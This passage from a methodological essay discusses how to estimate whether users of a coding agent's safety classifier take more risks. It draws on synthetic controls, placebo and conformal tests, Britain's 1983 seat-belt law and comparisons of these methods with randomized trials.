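The last column is the square root of the sum of the squared bias and the squared standard deviation. In the contaminated case, the researchers assumed that an analyst expected spillovers only between counties whose centers were within 30 km of each other. That rule identified 102 of the 928 untreated counties affected by the policy. The other 826 made up about 30% of the comparison group. Their average spillover was about 1.41, so the contamination formula predicts a bias of −0.30 × 1.41, or about −0.42, close to the bias in the simulation.

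Clean donors gave far more accurate estimates than a forecast. Contaminated donors were also more accurate than a forecast on average, because the simulation included large shocks common to all counties, which a forecast cannot anticipate. However, their bias was about three and a half times their standard deviation, so a 95% confidence interval, though narrow, would nearly always have excluded the true effect. An analyst using a forecast would at least see how uncertain the estimate was.

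Using contaminated donors gives a larger typical error than using none once their combined bias and noise exceed the error of the forecast. The regression on the original invented series had a standard error of about 0.6 points in week 52, allowing for autocorrelation. If the straight-line baseline were correct, a contamination bias of 1 point would therefore make the donors the worse choice.

A real case from the same paper shows how much the choice of comparison group can matter. After the 1994 bombing of a Jewish center in Buenos Aires, the government posted police outside Jewish and Muslim institutions, and researchers compared car thefts on protected and unprotected blocks. In September, thefts on protected blocks fell by 0.055 per block per month relative to blocks more than two blocks away, but by only 0.008 relative to blocks one block away. Forecasting from each block's own past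 gave an estimated fall of 0.046 on protected blocks. The same method gave an estimated fall of 0.032 one block away, though this was not statistically significant. If that fall was real, the nearest blocks were the worst controls, since the police deterred thieves there too. On the more distant blocks, thefts rose by an estimated 0.030, perhaps because thieves had moved there, so those blocks may not have been clean controls either.

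The equivalent for Claude Code would be to repeat the estimate with donor groups increasingly distant from the launch, such as other Team organizations, then Enterprise customers, then users of another company's agent. If the estimated offset grows with distance, news or early switching may have raised the outcome in the nearby groups. The offset could also grow because distant groups resemble the product less, so the analyst should compare each group's pre-launch fit before attributing the growth to contamination.

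### Placebo tests across donors

The uncertainty in a synthetic control is whether the weighted donors would have kept following the product without the safeguard, so the usual standard errors don't apply. Abadie and colleagues propose measuring this uncertainty with placebo tests. The analyst treats each donor in turn as if it had received the safeguard, builds a synthetic control for it from all the other units, and records the gap between the two after launch. The product's gap is evidence of an effect only if it is unusually large compared with the placebo gaps.

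Some donors are hard to match even before launch, so their large gaps are little help in judging whether the product's gap arose by chance. Dividing the typical size of each gap after launch by its typical size before launch accounts for this. If the product's gap is typically 0.6 points before launch and 3 points after, its ratio is 5. A donor with typical gaps of 2 points before and 4 points after has a larger gap after launch than the product, but a ratio of only 2.

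The p-value is the share of all units, including the product, whose ratio is at least as large as the product's. With J donors, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(J + 1). An analyst therefore needs at least 19 donors to reach 0.05, and with exactly 19, the product must have the largest ratio. With the three donors in the invented example, the p-value cannot be lower than 0.25, however large the offset.

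A company could get to 19 donors by splitting its Enterprise customers by industry, country or size. This helps if the segments behave somewhat independently, and the larger pool may also improve the match. But if the same news reaches every segment, it can contaminate them all, and the placebo test will not reveal it. Splitting also leaves fewer sessions in each segment, which makes its data noisier.

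Chernozhukov and colleagues note that the test has its exact statistical meaning only if the treatment was assigned at random, and that otherwise its result may need a looser interpretation. Anthropic did not choose at random which plans would switch first. It held back the plans whose administrators needed time to review the change, and companies with such administrators may also have steadier habits. If steadier donors have smaller ratios every autumn, the product could rank first even if the change had no effect.

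### Conformal inference with donors

Chernozhukov and colleagues' conformal test, which compares the product with itself in other weeks, also works with a synthetic control. The analyst fits the donor weights on all 52 weeks and uses the weekly gaps between the product and its synthetic control as the residuals. The smallest possible p-value depends on the number of weeks, not the number of donors, so an analyst with three good donors can reach 1/52.

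The conformal test needs a good synthetic control only for the product. A placebo test across donors also needs a reasonable synthetic control for every donor, which is hard when the donors are as different as a coding agent and an email assistant. In simulations with 19 pre-launch periods and 50 donors, where overfitting is a serious risk, the conformal test's false alarm rate stayed close to its intended level.

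The test can also produce a confidence interval for a single week, such as week 52. The analyst subtracts a candidate effect, say 2 points, from the product's value in that week, then calculates the weights from weeks 1 to 40 and week 52 together. If 2 points is right, the gap in week 52 should look like the gaps in the other 40 weeks. The analyst rejects the candidate if the week 52 gap is the largest or second largest of the 41, since 2/41 is just under 0.05. Repeating this for effects of 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on gives the range of effects consistent with the data.

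The method allows for some autocorrelation, but it assumes that the random part of the product's metric behaves the same way before and after launch. A burst of model releases in September that affected the product more than its donors would break that assumption. Contamination is a separate problem because the interval would surround the contaminated estimate.

Chernozhukov and colleagues also found that the usual restrictions on the weights did not make real effects easier to detect, even when the restrictions were correct. Incorrect restrictions sometimes made detection noticeably harder. They suggest the constrained lasso as an alternative, which permits negative weights but limits their total size. An analyst could use it to check the ordinary weights, though the resulting comparison is harder to explain.

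### Many accounts instead of a few segments

A company can build a counterfactual for each account from other accounts, instead of combining its users into a few segments. *Post Launch Evaluation of Policies in a High-Dimensional Setting* (Nassiri, Bayati and Cooprider, 2025) describes how to do this with up to hundreds of millions of units and fewer than 100 time periods. Cooprider and Bayati worked at Amazon, and Nassiri did the work there.

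With so many donors, overfitting is the main danger, so the researchers match donors to treated units before predicting outcomes. For each treated unit, the software keeps only the donors most similar in characteristics measured before launch. In Claude Code, it might match a Pro user with a year's experience and mostly web projects to Enterprise users with similar histories. A regression then predicts the treated unit's later outcomes from those of the matched donors. The researchers also exclude donors with strong connections to treated units. For a coding agent, these would include an Enterprise account whose owner also has a personal Pro account, since that person's habits could carry over from one to the other.

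The method was checked on past experiments in which a randomized control group showed the true effect. Before matching, the donors' 1st and 99th percentiles were −18.9 and 47.7, much more extreme than the control group's −0.7 and 22.6. After matching, they were −2.3 and 32.2. Matching also reduced the prediction error by about 10%. In one experiment, it removed a significant effect that the unmatched version had produced and the randomized comparison did not support.

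As with other forecasts tuned for accuracy, the predictions shared a bias. In one experiment the true effect was 0.17, but the method estimated 0.31. When the researchers trained it on three-month-old data, as they would have to when evaluating a launch three months later, it estimated 0.42. It also found a significant effect of −0.37 in the control group, where there was no effect.

To reduce the bias, the researchers changed how they chose between models. They had been comparing the size of the individual prediction errors, and they added about 20 times the absolute value of the average error, so a model that predicts too high or too low overall scores badly. The estimate in that experiment became 0.20 with recent data and 0.16 with old data, and the false effect disappeared. In another experiment, the estimate stayed at 0.15 against a true effect of 0.22. The researchers picked the factor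 of 20 because it worked best in their own experiments, so it may do less well elsewhere.

The invented series covers the twelve weeks from launch, about as long as the gap that caused the error in the original version. An analyst can look for the same error without a randomized experiment. Before the safeguard ships, the analyst picks a random group of donor accounts, pretends they received it twelve weeks earlier, and predicts their outcomes from the remaining donors. The average estimated effect should be close to zero. The treated accounts differ more from the donors than a random group of donors does, so the error in the real estimate could still be larger.

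## A precedent: Britain's 1983 seat-belt law

From January 31, 1983, drivers and front-seat passengers of cars and light vans in Great Britain had to wear a seat belt. Researchers had no exempt British drivers to use as donors for a synthetic control, so they evaluated the law with interrupted time series. The law did not protect pedestrians, cyclists or people in the back seat, but riskier driving would endanger them. Changes in their casualties therefore gave researchers a direct test of whether belted drivers took more risks (risk compensation).

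Belt wearing in front seats rose from about 40% to over 90% as soon as the law took effect, according to *Who doesn't wear seat belts*. Parliament had passed the law for a three-year trial, and in 1985 the transport minister Lynda Chalker invited James Durbin and Andrew Harvey, statisticians at the London School of Economics, to assess the evidence independently. She asked them to cover cyclists and pedestrians too, according to Hansard (1985), the record of parliamentary proceedings.

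### Durbin and Harvey's model

The academic version of their work is Harvey and Durbin (1986), in *The effects of seat belt legislation on British road casualties*. They fitted a structural time series model, the family to which CausalImpact belongs, to monthly casualties in each group of road users. In simplified form it is

log Y(t) = level(t) + season(t) + p log K(t) + q log F(t) + λ D + error

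Y is the number of casualties in month t, K is the distance people drove, and F is the price of petrol. D is 0 before the law and 1 from February 1983 on, so λ measures the jump when the law took effect. A λ of −0.26 means a 23% fall in casualties, since e^−0.26 is 0.77. The level can drift from month to month. R Documentation's *UKDriverDeaths* describes a public version of the data, which readers can use to refit the model for car occupants.

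The model should include traffic because more driving normally brings more casualties. But if people drove further because they felt safer, the traffic variable would account for the resulting casualties, and λ would measure only the change in harm at a given amount of driving.

### What happened to each group

The table gives Durbin and Harvey's estimates for people killed or seriously injured. Blakemore's *Trial goes full circle* reported these estimates from the government's 1985 evaluation.

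| Group | Covered by the law | Change in killed or seriously injured |
|---|---|---|
| Car drivers | Yes | −23% |
| Front-seat car passengers | Yes | About −30% |
| Light-van drivers | Yes | −20% |
| Light-van passengers | Yes | −22% |
| Rear-seat car passengers | No | +3%, not significant |
| Pedestrians | No | −0.5%, not significant |
| Cyclists | No | +5%, not significant |

In a separate analysis, *Trends in drink/driving revealed by recent road accident data*, Broughton (1990) estimated that the number of car occupants killed or seriously injured fell by 30% (90% interval 23% to 35%) and that deaths alone fell by 25% (19% to 31%). These estimates include rear passengers and the effect of new drink-driving rules that began in May 1983, so they don't measure the effect of the belt law alone.

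Durbin and Harvey found substantial reductions in every group the law covered and no statistically significant change in the other three. Chalker told Parliament in December 1985 that a further study by the two men had confirmed the main report (Hansard, 1985). At the end of the trial, MPs voted by a large majority to make the law permanent.

### Reading the groups without protection

A seat belt does not protect pedestrians, so its engineering effect on them is zero. If nothing else changed, a rise in the harm pedestrians suffer directly measures the change in drivers' behavior.

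Suppose drivers took more risks after the law, which raised pedestrian injuries by 4% and the risk to drivers themselves by the same fraction. The 77% of harm that remained for drivers would then equal (1 − e) × 1.04, which makes e 26%. The realized reduction was 23%, so drivers would have lost about 11% of the belt's protection. Pedestrians, who gained nothing from the law, would also have suffered more injuries.

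The same groups cannot serve as ordinary controls in that calculation. *Legislation for Seat Belt Use In Britain* (1984), an early report on the law, treated rear passengers, pedestrians and motorcyclists as control casualties, and Wagenaar, Maybee and Sullivan (1988), in *Mandatory Seat Belt Laws in Eight States*, compared front-seat deaths with deaths in groups the American laws did not cover. Such a comparison removes the effect of bad weather or heavier traffic, but it also removes the effect of any bolder driving the law causes. In the example, dividing 0.77 by 1.04 gives 0.74, a 26% reduction, which is the engineering effect and not what drivers actually gained.

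Pedestrians are the best test of the three groups Durbin and Harvey used, since few people start or stop walking because of a belt law. Rear-seat casualties could rise even if everyone drove as before, because passengers who disliked belts could move to the back seat. Motorcyclists are a poor test because on February 1, 1983, the day after the belt law began, learner riders were no longer allowed to ride machines above 125 cc.

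### Why some analyses found more injured pedestrians

The raw figures seemed to support risk compensation. Ministers told Parliament in April 1985 that the number of car occupants killed or seriously injured had fallen by 19%, while the numbers of pedestrians and cyclists killed or seriously injured by cars had risen by 5% and 19% respectively (Hansard, 1985). Comparing two periods this way doesn't account for trends or traffic.

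Government researchers then fitted models and reached different conclusions. In *Road casualties in Great Britain during the first year with seat-belt legislation*, Scott and Willis (1985) allowed for trend, season and traffic and found no convincing evidence of harm to pedestrians, cyclists or motorcyclists. The Department of Transport's report of the same year found increases of 4% to 7% in pedestrian casualties, which were statistically significant for non-fatal injuries.

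Broughton traced the discrepancy to the baseline. The earlier official model assumed that, apart from seasonal variation, the logarithm of casualties followed a straight line with one jump in early 1983. But pedestrian casualties had risen and fallen several times since 1979. When a straight line is fitted to data like that, casualties in the months after the law can be above the line even if nothing changed when the law began.

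Broughton replaced the line with a quadratic spline, a chain of curved segments that join smoothly. The curve could bend at six-month intervals, and the model included a bend only if it improved the fit enough to justify the extra term. The table shows the resulting estimates for pedestrians between 4 am and 10 pm, a window that largely excludes the hours when drink-driving was most common.

| Pedestrian casualties, 4 am–10 pm | Estimated change | 90% interval |
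|---|---|---|
| Deaths | +5% | −3% to +15% |
| Killed or seriously injured | −3% | −7% to +1% |
| All injuries | 0% | −4% to +4% |

The apparent rise in injuries disappeared. Broughton concluded that the risk compensation claim about pedestrians "can now be discounted". That is fair for injuries but too strong for deaths, because the interval for deaths includes a rise of 15%. Broughton argued that chance was the likelier cause, since more deaths alongside fewer serious injuries made no sense as a response to belts. The argument is reasonable, because faster driving could turn some serious injuries into deaths but would hardly reduce the combined total.

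A flexible baseline can hide a gradual response. The spline cannot jump, so the step term can still measure a sudden change in February 1983. But if drivers gradually took more risks over a year as they got used to their belts, the spline could bend upwards and absorb the whole response. Durbin and Harvey's drifting level has the same limitation, so both analyses are good evidence against an immediate offset but weaker evidence against a slow one.

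There is less evidence on cyclists. Durbin and Harvey found a 5% rise among cyclists that was compatible with chance, and Broughton did not analyze cyclists separately. *The Effects of Mandatory Seatbelt Use in Great Britain* (1985) attributed the changes among other road users to normal seasonal and annual variation.

### John Adams's reading

John Adams of University College London had predicted an offset before the law took effect. *The Efficacy of Seat Belt Legislation* (1982) proposed that protecting car occupants from the consequences of bad driving encourages bad driving. Adams had found that road deaths fell further after the 1973 oil crisis in countries without belt laws than in countries with them. The two groups of countries may have differed in many other ways, but a critique the Department commissioned also found no detectable effect of belt laws on death rates in eight European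 countries. According to Adams's *Seat belt legislation and the Isles Report*, the Department did not publish the critique, which became public only in 1985.

Commercial Motor reported Adams's observation that cars and light vans killed 8% more pedestrians and cyclists in the 11 months after the law began. Later, in *Seat belts*, he divided pedestrian and cyclist deaths by car-occupant deaths. This ratio fell from 0.96 in 1970 to 0.81 in 1982, jumped to 1.00 in 1983 and did not drop below 0.81 again until 1989. He took the jump as a sign that the law had moved danger from drivers to the people outside their cars.

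But the ratio also rises if belts save car occupants and don't affect anyone else. If car-occupant deaths fall by 19% and other deaths don't change, a ratio of 0.81 becomes 1.00. The ratio would rise by the same amount if car-occupant deaths fell by 15% and pedestrian and cyclist deaths rose by 5%. Only the separate series can show whether deaths outside cars rose above their trend.

Adams also noted that road deaths, excluding motorcyclists, had been falling before 1983 but then stayed at or above that year's level until 1991. Growing traffic could also produce this pattern, which is why Durbin and Harvey included distance driven.

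Adams's criticism of the government's later claims is stronger. The Department said in 1985 that the law saved at least 200 lives a year. *Myth Inflation* (Adams, 2008) points out that by the law's 25th anniversary the official figure was 60,000 lives in total, or 2,400 a year. Adams compared that figure with a similar estimate by Richards and colleagues, which assumed that belts are 61% effective at preventing death in a crash and took no account of changes in driving. That calculation measures the engineering effect of all belt wearing, including by the roughly 40% who already wore belts before the law, so it cannot show how many lives the law saved.

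Defenders of the law conceded some of Adams's case. In a 2008 reply in the statistics magazine *Significance*, Richard Allsop and colleagues put the net saving in the first year at 164 lives. According to Adams, they wrote that extra deaths among pedestrians and cyclists had "appreciably offset" the gain to car occupants. This fits poorly with Broughton's conclusion, although an interval from 3% fewer to 15% more pedestrian deaths is consistent with both. Allsop and colleagues argued that society could not reject every measure whose benefits and smaller harms fall on different people. Adams compared this to a lottery that picks healthy people to donate organs, since one donor could save several patients. They disagreed about whether lives saved among drivers can justify deaths among people who had no say, which better data would not settle.

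### The drink-driving rules of May 1983

On May 6, 1983, three months after the belt law, the government introduced breath tests whose results could serve as evidence in court, along with heavier penalties for drink-driving. Adams argued that almost all of the fall in driver deaths in 1983 was among drivers with alcohol in their blood. A belt should protect sober and drunk drivers alike, so he credited the breath tests.

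Broughton's model had a step for each date, but the dates were only three months apart, too close to separate the two effects reliably. Broughton used the time of day instead. Drink-driving is concentrated between 10 pm and 4 am. In 1987, 13.7% of drivers who had accidents in those hours failed a breath test, compared with 1.4% at other times. Belt wearing had risen by a similar amount at all hours, so any extra fall at night was probably due to the drink-driving rules.

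All injuries fell by 9% in the daytime and 22% at night. Since 0.78/0.91 is 0.86, the drink-driving rules appear to have cut night-time injuries by about 14%. Broughton estimated the effect of the motorcycle restriction from daytime motorcycle casualties, then subtracted both effects from the combined total to find the effect of belts. The table shows casualties avoided in the first year, with 90% intervals.

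| Measure | Deaths | Killed or seriously injured |
|---|---|---|
| Compulsory belts | 372 (−45 to 755) | 6,120 (2,750 to 9,260) |
| Drink-driving rules | 65 (−170 to 280) | 2,510 (1,560 to 3,390) |
| Limits on learner motorcyclists | 54 (−40 to 145) | 2,760 (1,600 to 3,780) |

Broughton called the success of all three measures "beyond reasonable doubt". That holds for serious injuries, but every interval for deaths includes zero. Each subtraction used to separate the measures adds uncertainty to the estimates.

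The daytime figures are the best evidence against Adams. Few drivers in accidents between 4 am and 10 pm failed a breath test, yet car-occupant deaths in those hours fell by 20% on urban roads (3% to 35%) and 19% on rural roads (7% to 29%). Some people drive drunk before 10 pm, though, and Broughton's method attributes part of the breath-test rules' effect on them to belts. The belt law probably accounts for most of the fall in deaths, but the breath tests may have saved more than the 65 lives shown in the table.

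### The same test for a coding agent

An analyst can look for harm that riskier use would increase and that the safeguard does not prevent. For a coding agent with a command classifier, one such outcome is the share of the agent's merged pull requests that the team later undoes because the code was faulty. The classifier doesn't check whether a billing calculation is right, for example. If users stop reviewing the agent's work because they trust the classifier, more faulty code should be merged.

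In an invented example, the analyst's model projects that teams would undo 4.0 of every 100 such pull requests without the safeguard, but they undo 4.4. Harm per unit of work is therefore 10% higher than projected. If users have become equally careless about dangerous commands, v is 0.10, the value that raised the invented classifier's offset share from 8.7% to 16.2%. The equal increase is an assumption, like the earlier one that drivers' own risk would rise as much as their risk to pedestrians.

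The British dispute suggests several precautions:

- The analyst should model the number of faulty pull requests and the total number separately, because a ratio can change through either one.
- Users may hand over harder tasks once the safeguard arrives, and harder tasks produce more faults even under careful review. This resembles passengers moving to the back seat, and comparing tasks of similar size and type reduces the problem.
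- A better model released near the launch would lower the fault rate and could hide an offset.
- Pull requests that people on the same teams wrote without an agent can serve as a further check. If teams undo more of those too, they may simply have become stricter about quality. British researchers had a similar warning when casualties among bus, coach and lorry occupants rose significantly after January 1983, since the belt law could hardly have caused that.

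Outcomes must also be frequent enough to measure. With ten years of national data, Broughton could rule out a rise of more than about 4% in daytime pedestrian injuries but not a 15% rise in deaths. Faulty pull requests are common enough for a large company to track weekly. Deleted customer databases matter far more but are probably too rare for any time series to detect a modest increase.

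## How often these methods have matched randomized trials

The dispute over Britain's seat-belt law lasted for decades partly because no randomized trial could show which estimates were right. Where a trial exists, researchers can use it to check other methods through a within-study comparison. They discard the trial's control group, estimate the effect from the treated group by another method, and compare that estimate with the trial's result. Baicker and Svoronos (2019), in *Testing the Validity of the Single Interrupted Time Series Design*, trace this approach to Robert LaLonde's 1986 study of an American job-training program, in which the other methods often missed the trial's result by a wide margin. They applied the approach to interrupted time series, and the results were discouraging.

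### The Oregon Medicaid lottery

In 2008 Oregon expanded Medicaid, the US public health insurance for people on low incomes, by drawing 30,000 names from a waiting list of 90,000. Baicker and Svoronos used emergency-room records for 24,646 people on the list in the Portland area, 9,626 of whom had won the chance to apply. Over the next 19 months, winners averaged 0.101 more emergency visits than losers, a 10% increase.

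The researchers then kept only the data on lottery winners. They divided 2007 to 2009 into 72 two-week periods, 31 of them before the lottery, and fitted a segmented regression with Newey-West standard errors. They also tried three common corrections.

| Method | Effect on visits per person | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Randomized trial | +0.101 | 0.029 |
| Segmented regression | −0.280 | 0.087 |
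| With flu rates added | −0.291 | 0.104 |
| With separate terms for the sign-up months | −0.069 | 0.083 |
| With each winner's own notification date | −0.228 | 0.056 |

Analysts in Oregon would have concluded that insurance sharply reduced emergency visits, when it had increased them. Three of the four versions of the analysis gave significantly negative estimates, so their agreement would have made the wrong answer look reliable.

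The error came from the baseline. Visits were rising before the lottery, and extending that trend gives about 1.4 visits per person over the 19 months, but the control group made only 1.02. Almost nine-tenths of the false effect comes from the slope change, because the effect of a small error in the trend grows with each of the 41 later periods.

Baicker and Svoronos suspect that much of the rise came from how people joined the list. Sign-up opened in January 2008, and hospitals probably encouraged uninsured patients to enter. People who needed emergency care that winter were therefore more likely to be in the sample, and their visits would have fallen again even without insurance. Economists call this Ashenfelter's dip, after a 1978 study of job training. People often enroll in training just after losing work, so their earnings dip beforehand and recover afterwards whether or not the training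 helps.

A simple before-and-after comparison gave +0.037, which at least has the right sign. It averages a temporary spike into the baseline, whereas a regression can fit a trend to the spike and extend it for months.

Baicker and Svoronos call all four versions a complete failure, which is slightly too harsh. Modeling the sign-up months separately removed three-quarters of the false effect, and the remaining difference from the trial's result could be due to chance. This supports their explanation, although the estimate still had the wrong sign.

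They also found that the series was too unstable for a straight-line projection. A test that searches for the largest break in a series placed it at the end of December 2007, just before sign-up opened, not at the lottery in March. A second test found 11 significant breaks before the lottery and six after it. They recommend running both tests before relying on a time series without a comparison group. They advise against the design when people enter the sample because of their recent outcomes, or when the metric spikes or dips just before the launch. They offer these conditions as hypotheses, since one failure isn't enough to establish them.

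*Evaluating Health Interventions Over Time* (Svoronos, 2016) reanalyzed a randomized trial of a campaign in Uganda that encouraged people to use rapid malaria tests. The interrupted time series gave almost the same estimate and standard error as the trial. The Ugandan data passed the stability tests, and unlike in Oregon, people had not selected themselves into the sample.

### Nine comparisons from health care

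Fretheim, Zhang and colleagues (2015) reached a more favorable conclusion in *A reanalysis of cluster randomized trials showed interrupted time-series studies were valuable*. They reanalyzed eight trials that had randomized groups such as clinics or hospitals, which gave nine comparisons because one trial tested two interventions. They covered the published results with sticky notes until they had finished, to avoid being influenced by them. In eight of the nine comparisons, the 95% intervals from the time series and the trial overlapped.

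This evidence is weaker than it seems because only four of the trials had at least six time points on each side of the intervention, the minimum the researchers considered reliable. The others had intervals so wide that overlap did little to show agreement.

The four longer series gave mixed results. The methods agreed closely on the effects of an electronic alert that reminded doctors to record diagnoses, and of a program to change how doctors prescribed blood-pressure drugs. For special hospital units for chest pain, the time series estimated that admissions fell by 5.2 percentage points (1.3 to 9.0), while the trial estimated a rise of 1.5 points (−2.7 to 5.8). The intervals overlap, so the case counts as agreement, but the estimates point in opposite directions, which would matter to a hospital manager. The trial may have been the less informative of the two, because its standard analysis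 ignored the different trends in the two groups before the units opened.

The time series analysis clearly disagreed with the randomized result only in the fourth trial. Doctors in England received short educational messages about diabetes care, and the share of patients meeting a blood-sugar target stopped falling when the messages began, so the analysis indicated that the messages had worked. But the share also stopped falling in the control practices, for reasons nobody has identified. When Fretheim and colleagues subtracted the control series from the treated one, the estimate matched the trial.

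A time series can also show how an effect changes over time, which a trial's average does not. In the alert trial, the effect was large at first and then faded, probably because doctors first had a backlog of unrecorded diagnoses to clear. An offset driven by curiosity could fade in the same way.

### Time series with a comparison group

A comparative interrupted time series estimates how far the treated group departed from its earlier trend, then subtracts the departure of a nonrandomized comparison group. *Internal and External Validity of the Comparative Interrupted Time-Series Design* combined 12 studies that tested the design against a more trustworthy benchmark, which was a randomized trial in ten of them. The average bias was between −0.01 and 0.042 standard deviations of the outcome, and all but one of the individual estimates were within 0.10 standard deviations of the benchmark.

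That is good performance, but an error that hardly matters for school test scores could be larger than the whole offset. If 12.6% of sessions have production access, the standard deviation across individual sessions is about 33 percentage points. An error of 0.10 standard deviations would be 3.3 points, twice the 1.64-point effect in the invented series. The conversion is rough because the 12 studies measured quite different outcomes.

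How closely these methods match randomized trials depends on the comparison group. In three comparisons with education trials, *The Validity and Precision of the Comparative Interrupted Time Series Design* found no bias when the two groups' earlier trends differed in a clear way that a model could capture. When the differences were volatile, results were mixed, and matching on both past outcomes and demographic traits worked best. *Are Difference in Difference and Interrupted Time Series Methods An Effective Way* (Wing, 2014) used a trial in three states that let Medicaid patients direct their own care. Comparison groups from the same state did better than groups from other states, and modeling the trends also helped. For Claude Code, these results favor Enterprise customers over users of a rival agent as donors.

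### Tests on online platforms

The test closest to a software launch is an Amazon study that matched treated units to similar donors. Nassiri and colleagues reanalyzed six past experiments without using their control groups, and all six estimates agreed with the experiments on the direction of the effect and whether it was statistically significant.

The estimated effect sizes were less accurate. In the four experiments with a significant effect, the first version of the method gave estimates 18% too small, 82% too large, 8% too small and 32% too small. If the invented synthetic control estimate of 3 points were 82% too large, the true effect would be about 1.6 points. If it were 32% too small, the true effect would be about 4.4 points. The correction for shared bias reduced the first three errors to 4%, 18% and 3% but left the last unchanged.

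Comparing users who received a feature with users who did not, over the same dates, performs much worse. *Close Enough?* (Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer, 2022) tested this on 663 advertising experiments at Facebook. It compared people who saw an ad with people in the same test group who did not, adjusting for more than 5,000 user characteristics. For purchases and similar outcomes, the median estimated increase was 5% in the randomized experiments and 24% with the better of the two non-randomized methods. The main problem was that Facebook's system chose who saw each ad using information that the company did not store.

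People also turn on a safeguard for reasons that a company's logs may not record. *Causal Inference Struggles with Agency on Online Platforms* (2021) made four similar comparisons at Twitter to test estimates that rely on users' own choices, and as its title suggests, those estimates performed poorly. Both studies are reasons to distrust a comparison between early adopters of auto mode and other users, even after detailed adjustment.

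### How a safeguard launch compares

The August 2026 change to Claude Code has some of the features that accompanied success in these studies. The default changed for whole plans at once, so people did not enter the treated group because of a recent burst of risky work. An analysis that measures from the day each user opted in would lose this advantage, because someone who turns on auto mode in April may be starting a large project with hundreds of prompts, and their delegation would have changed anyway.

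Even the fixed cohort of accounts active in the eight weeks before the announcement has a mild form of the problem, because it includes people who happened to be unusually busy then. The earlier cohort from May also includes such people, so comparing the two should cancel most of this error.

The stability of the trend in production access is more doubtful, because any of the summer's model releases could have changed it. Break tests would probably detect some of these changes, but they can also flag lingering shocks as breaks, so the analyst needs versions that allow for autocorrelation.

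The evidence that a sharp start matters is weaker. The alert trial had a large, immediate jump that was easy to see, but a gradual start does not explain the failure in Oregon. The state notified winners in eight rounds over six months, yet aligning the data to each person's notification date barely improved the estimate. The Oregon result does suggest that a slope change deserves less trust than a jump. In the invented series, the jump accounts for 1.2 of the 1.64 points, so an analyst can be more confident in that part than in the continued growth after launch.

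### When an incident sets the launch date

Companies sometimes ship a safeguard because something has just gone wrong. Nassiri and colleagues list urgent need among the reasons for launching without an experiment, so an analyst may often have neither a control group nor a normal baseline.

Suppose an agent deletes a customer's database in week 37 of the invented series, and the news lowers production access by 1.5 points for four weeks. The company ships a safeguard in week 41 that has no effect on behavior. As users forget the incident, access rises to 1 point below its usual line in week 41 and half a point below in week 42, and is back to normal from week 43.

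A segmented regression fitted to noise-free data would estimate that the safeguard raised production access by 0.96 points in week 52. This false offset is nearly 60% as large as the real one in the original series. The incident pulls the end of the baseline down, and the recovery makes the line after launch steeper.

An incident can also hide an offset. Suppose a popular tutorial shows people how to connect their agents to live databases, and the company rushes out a safeguard because production access is climbing fast. If interest would have faded anyway, the regression still projects the climb forward, so the return to normal looks like greater caution. Oregon's false drop in visits arose in much the same way.

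The usual remedy is to leave out the disturbed weeks. In the database example, dropping weeks 37 to 42 gives the correct answer of zero. The analyst should set the start of this window from the date of the incident, because choosing it by eye makes it easy to pick the start that gives the expected result.

But dropping weeks assumes that users would have returned to their old habits without the safeguard. If they came back only because they trusted the classifier, the recovery is a response to the safeguard, and an analysis that leaves out the dip would miss it. Earlier incidents that were not followed by a safeguard can show how quickly people usually return. Donors can also help, but Baicker and Svoronos warn that a comparison group corrects this error only if it has the same dip. Enterprise customers who read the same news might qualify, while users of a product for writing emails would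 not.

Auto mode doesn't appear to be a case of this kind, since its long preview and advance announcement suggest a planned launch.

### Testing the method on a company's own experiments

A company that randomizes most of its feature launches can run its own within-study comparisons. For each past experiment, an analyst who has not seen the result applies the method planned for the safeguard, with the same baseline length and reporting week, to data from only the users who got the feature. The method's error is the difference between its estimate and the experiment's result.

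Let T be the treated group's value in the reporting week, C the control group's value and F the forecast from the treated group's past. Then

error = (T − F) − (T − C) = C − F

T cancels out, so the error measures only how well the forecast predicted outcomes for people who never received the feature. A small or disappointing experiment is as useful for testing the forecast as a successful one.

The table gives invented results for eight past launches, in percentage points of production access in the twelfth week.

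| Past launch | Randomized result | Time-series estimate | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| File search | 0.0 | 0.9 | +0.9 |
| Plan editor | 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.4 |
| Team templates | 0.3 | 1.6 | +1.3 |
| Session history | 0.1 | 0.3 | +0.2 |
| Cost display | −0.3 | −1.0 | −0.7 |
| Cloud connector | 1.4 | 2.5 | +1.1 |
| Code comparison view | 0.0 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Shared settings | 0.2 | 0.8 | +0.6 |

The errors average +0.35 points, with a standard deviation of 0.74. Subtracting the average from the safeguard's estimate of 1.64 gives 1.29. The 95% interval for a new launch extends 2.365 × 0.74 × √(1 + 1/8), or about 1.85 points, in each direction, where 2.365 is the multiplier for a sample of eight. This is more than two standard deviations because eight errors give only a rough idea of the spread.

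The effect is then between −0.6 and 3.1 points, compared with 0.4 to 2.9 from the regression alone. The offset could have cancelled about 19% of the invented classifier's benefit, or none of it. This interval replaces the regression's interval rather than adding to it, because the past errors already include ordinary weekly noise.

An average error of 0.35 could easily be due to chance in a sample of eight, so the analyst might prefer not to subtract it. Treating the true average error as zero gives an interval of −0.1 to 3.4, which also includes zero.

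Small control groups also add noise to the measured forecast errors. If a past experiment held out 2,000 sessions a week, chance alone would move the control group's share by about 0.7 points. That would account for nearly all of the spread in the table, and the analyst would mistake noise in the experiments for forecast error. Large control groups avoid this. With smaller ones, the analyst can subtract the estimated variance of the control group's share from the variance of the errors. The new launch has no control group, so its uncertainty does not include that noise.

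Placebo dates also show how far a forecast misses when nothing has happened, but they are arbitrary. Errors from past launches include some of the confounding that affects a real launch, because the company chose those weeks and often released other things at the same time.

An analyst with many more experiments could try to predict which launches have large effects. Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2023), in *Predicted Incrementality by Experimentation (PIE) for Ad Measurement*, used 2,226 advertising experiments at Meta to train a model that predicts a campaign's true effect from features such as its budget and the number of purchases that followed a click. Meta could then estimate the effects of campaigns that had no control group. The model explained 88% of the variation in effects when trained on all the experiments, 72% with 400 and only 37% with 50. A company with eight experiments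 should therefore use the simple spread of errors.

Accuracy also fell by 21.3 percentage points when the model predicted campaigns from a year missing from its training data, and by 25 points for travel advertisers when it had learned only from other industries. Agents change quickly, so errors from last year's launches may not predict this year's, and a company should give more weight to recent launches. A safeguard that arrives with news coverage or after an incident also differs from an ordinary feature. If the company has randomized any earlier safety features, even two or three, the analyst should check whether their errors were larger than those of the other launches. If so, the interval from all eight launches is too narrow.
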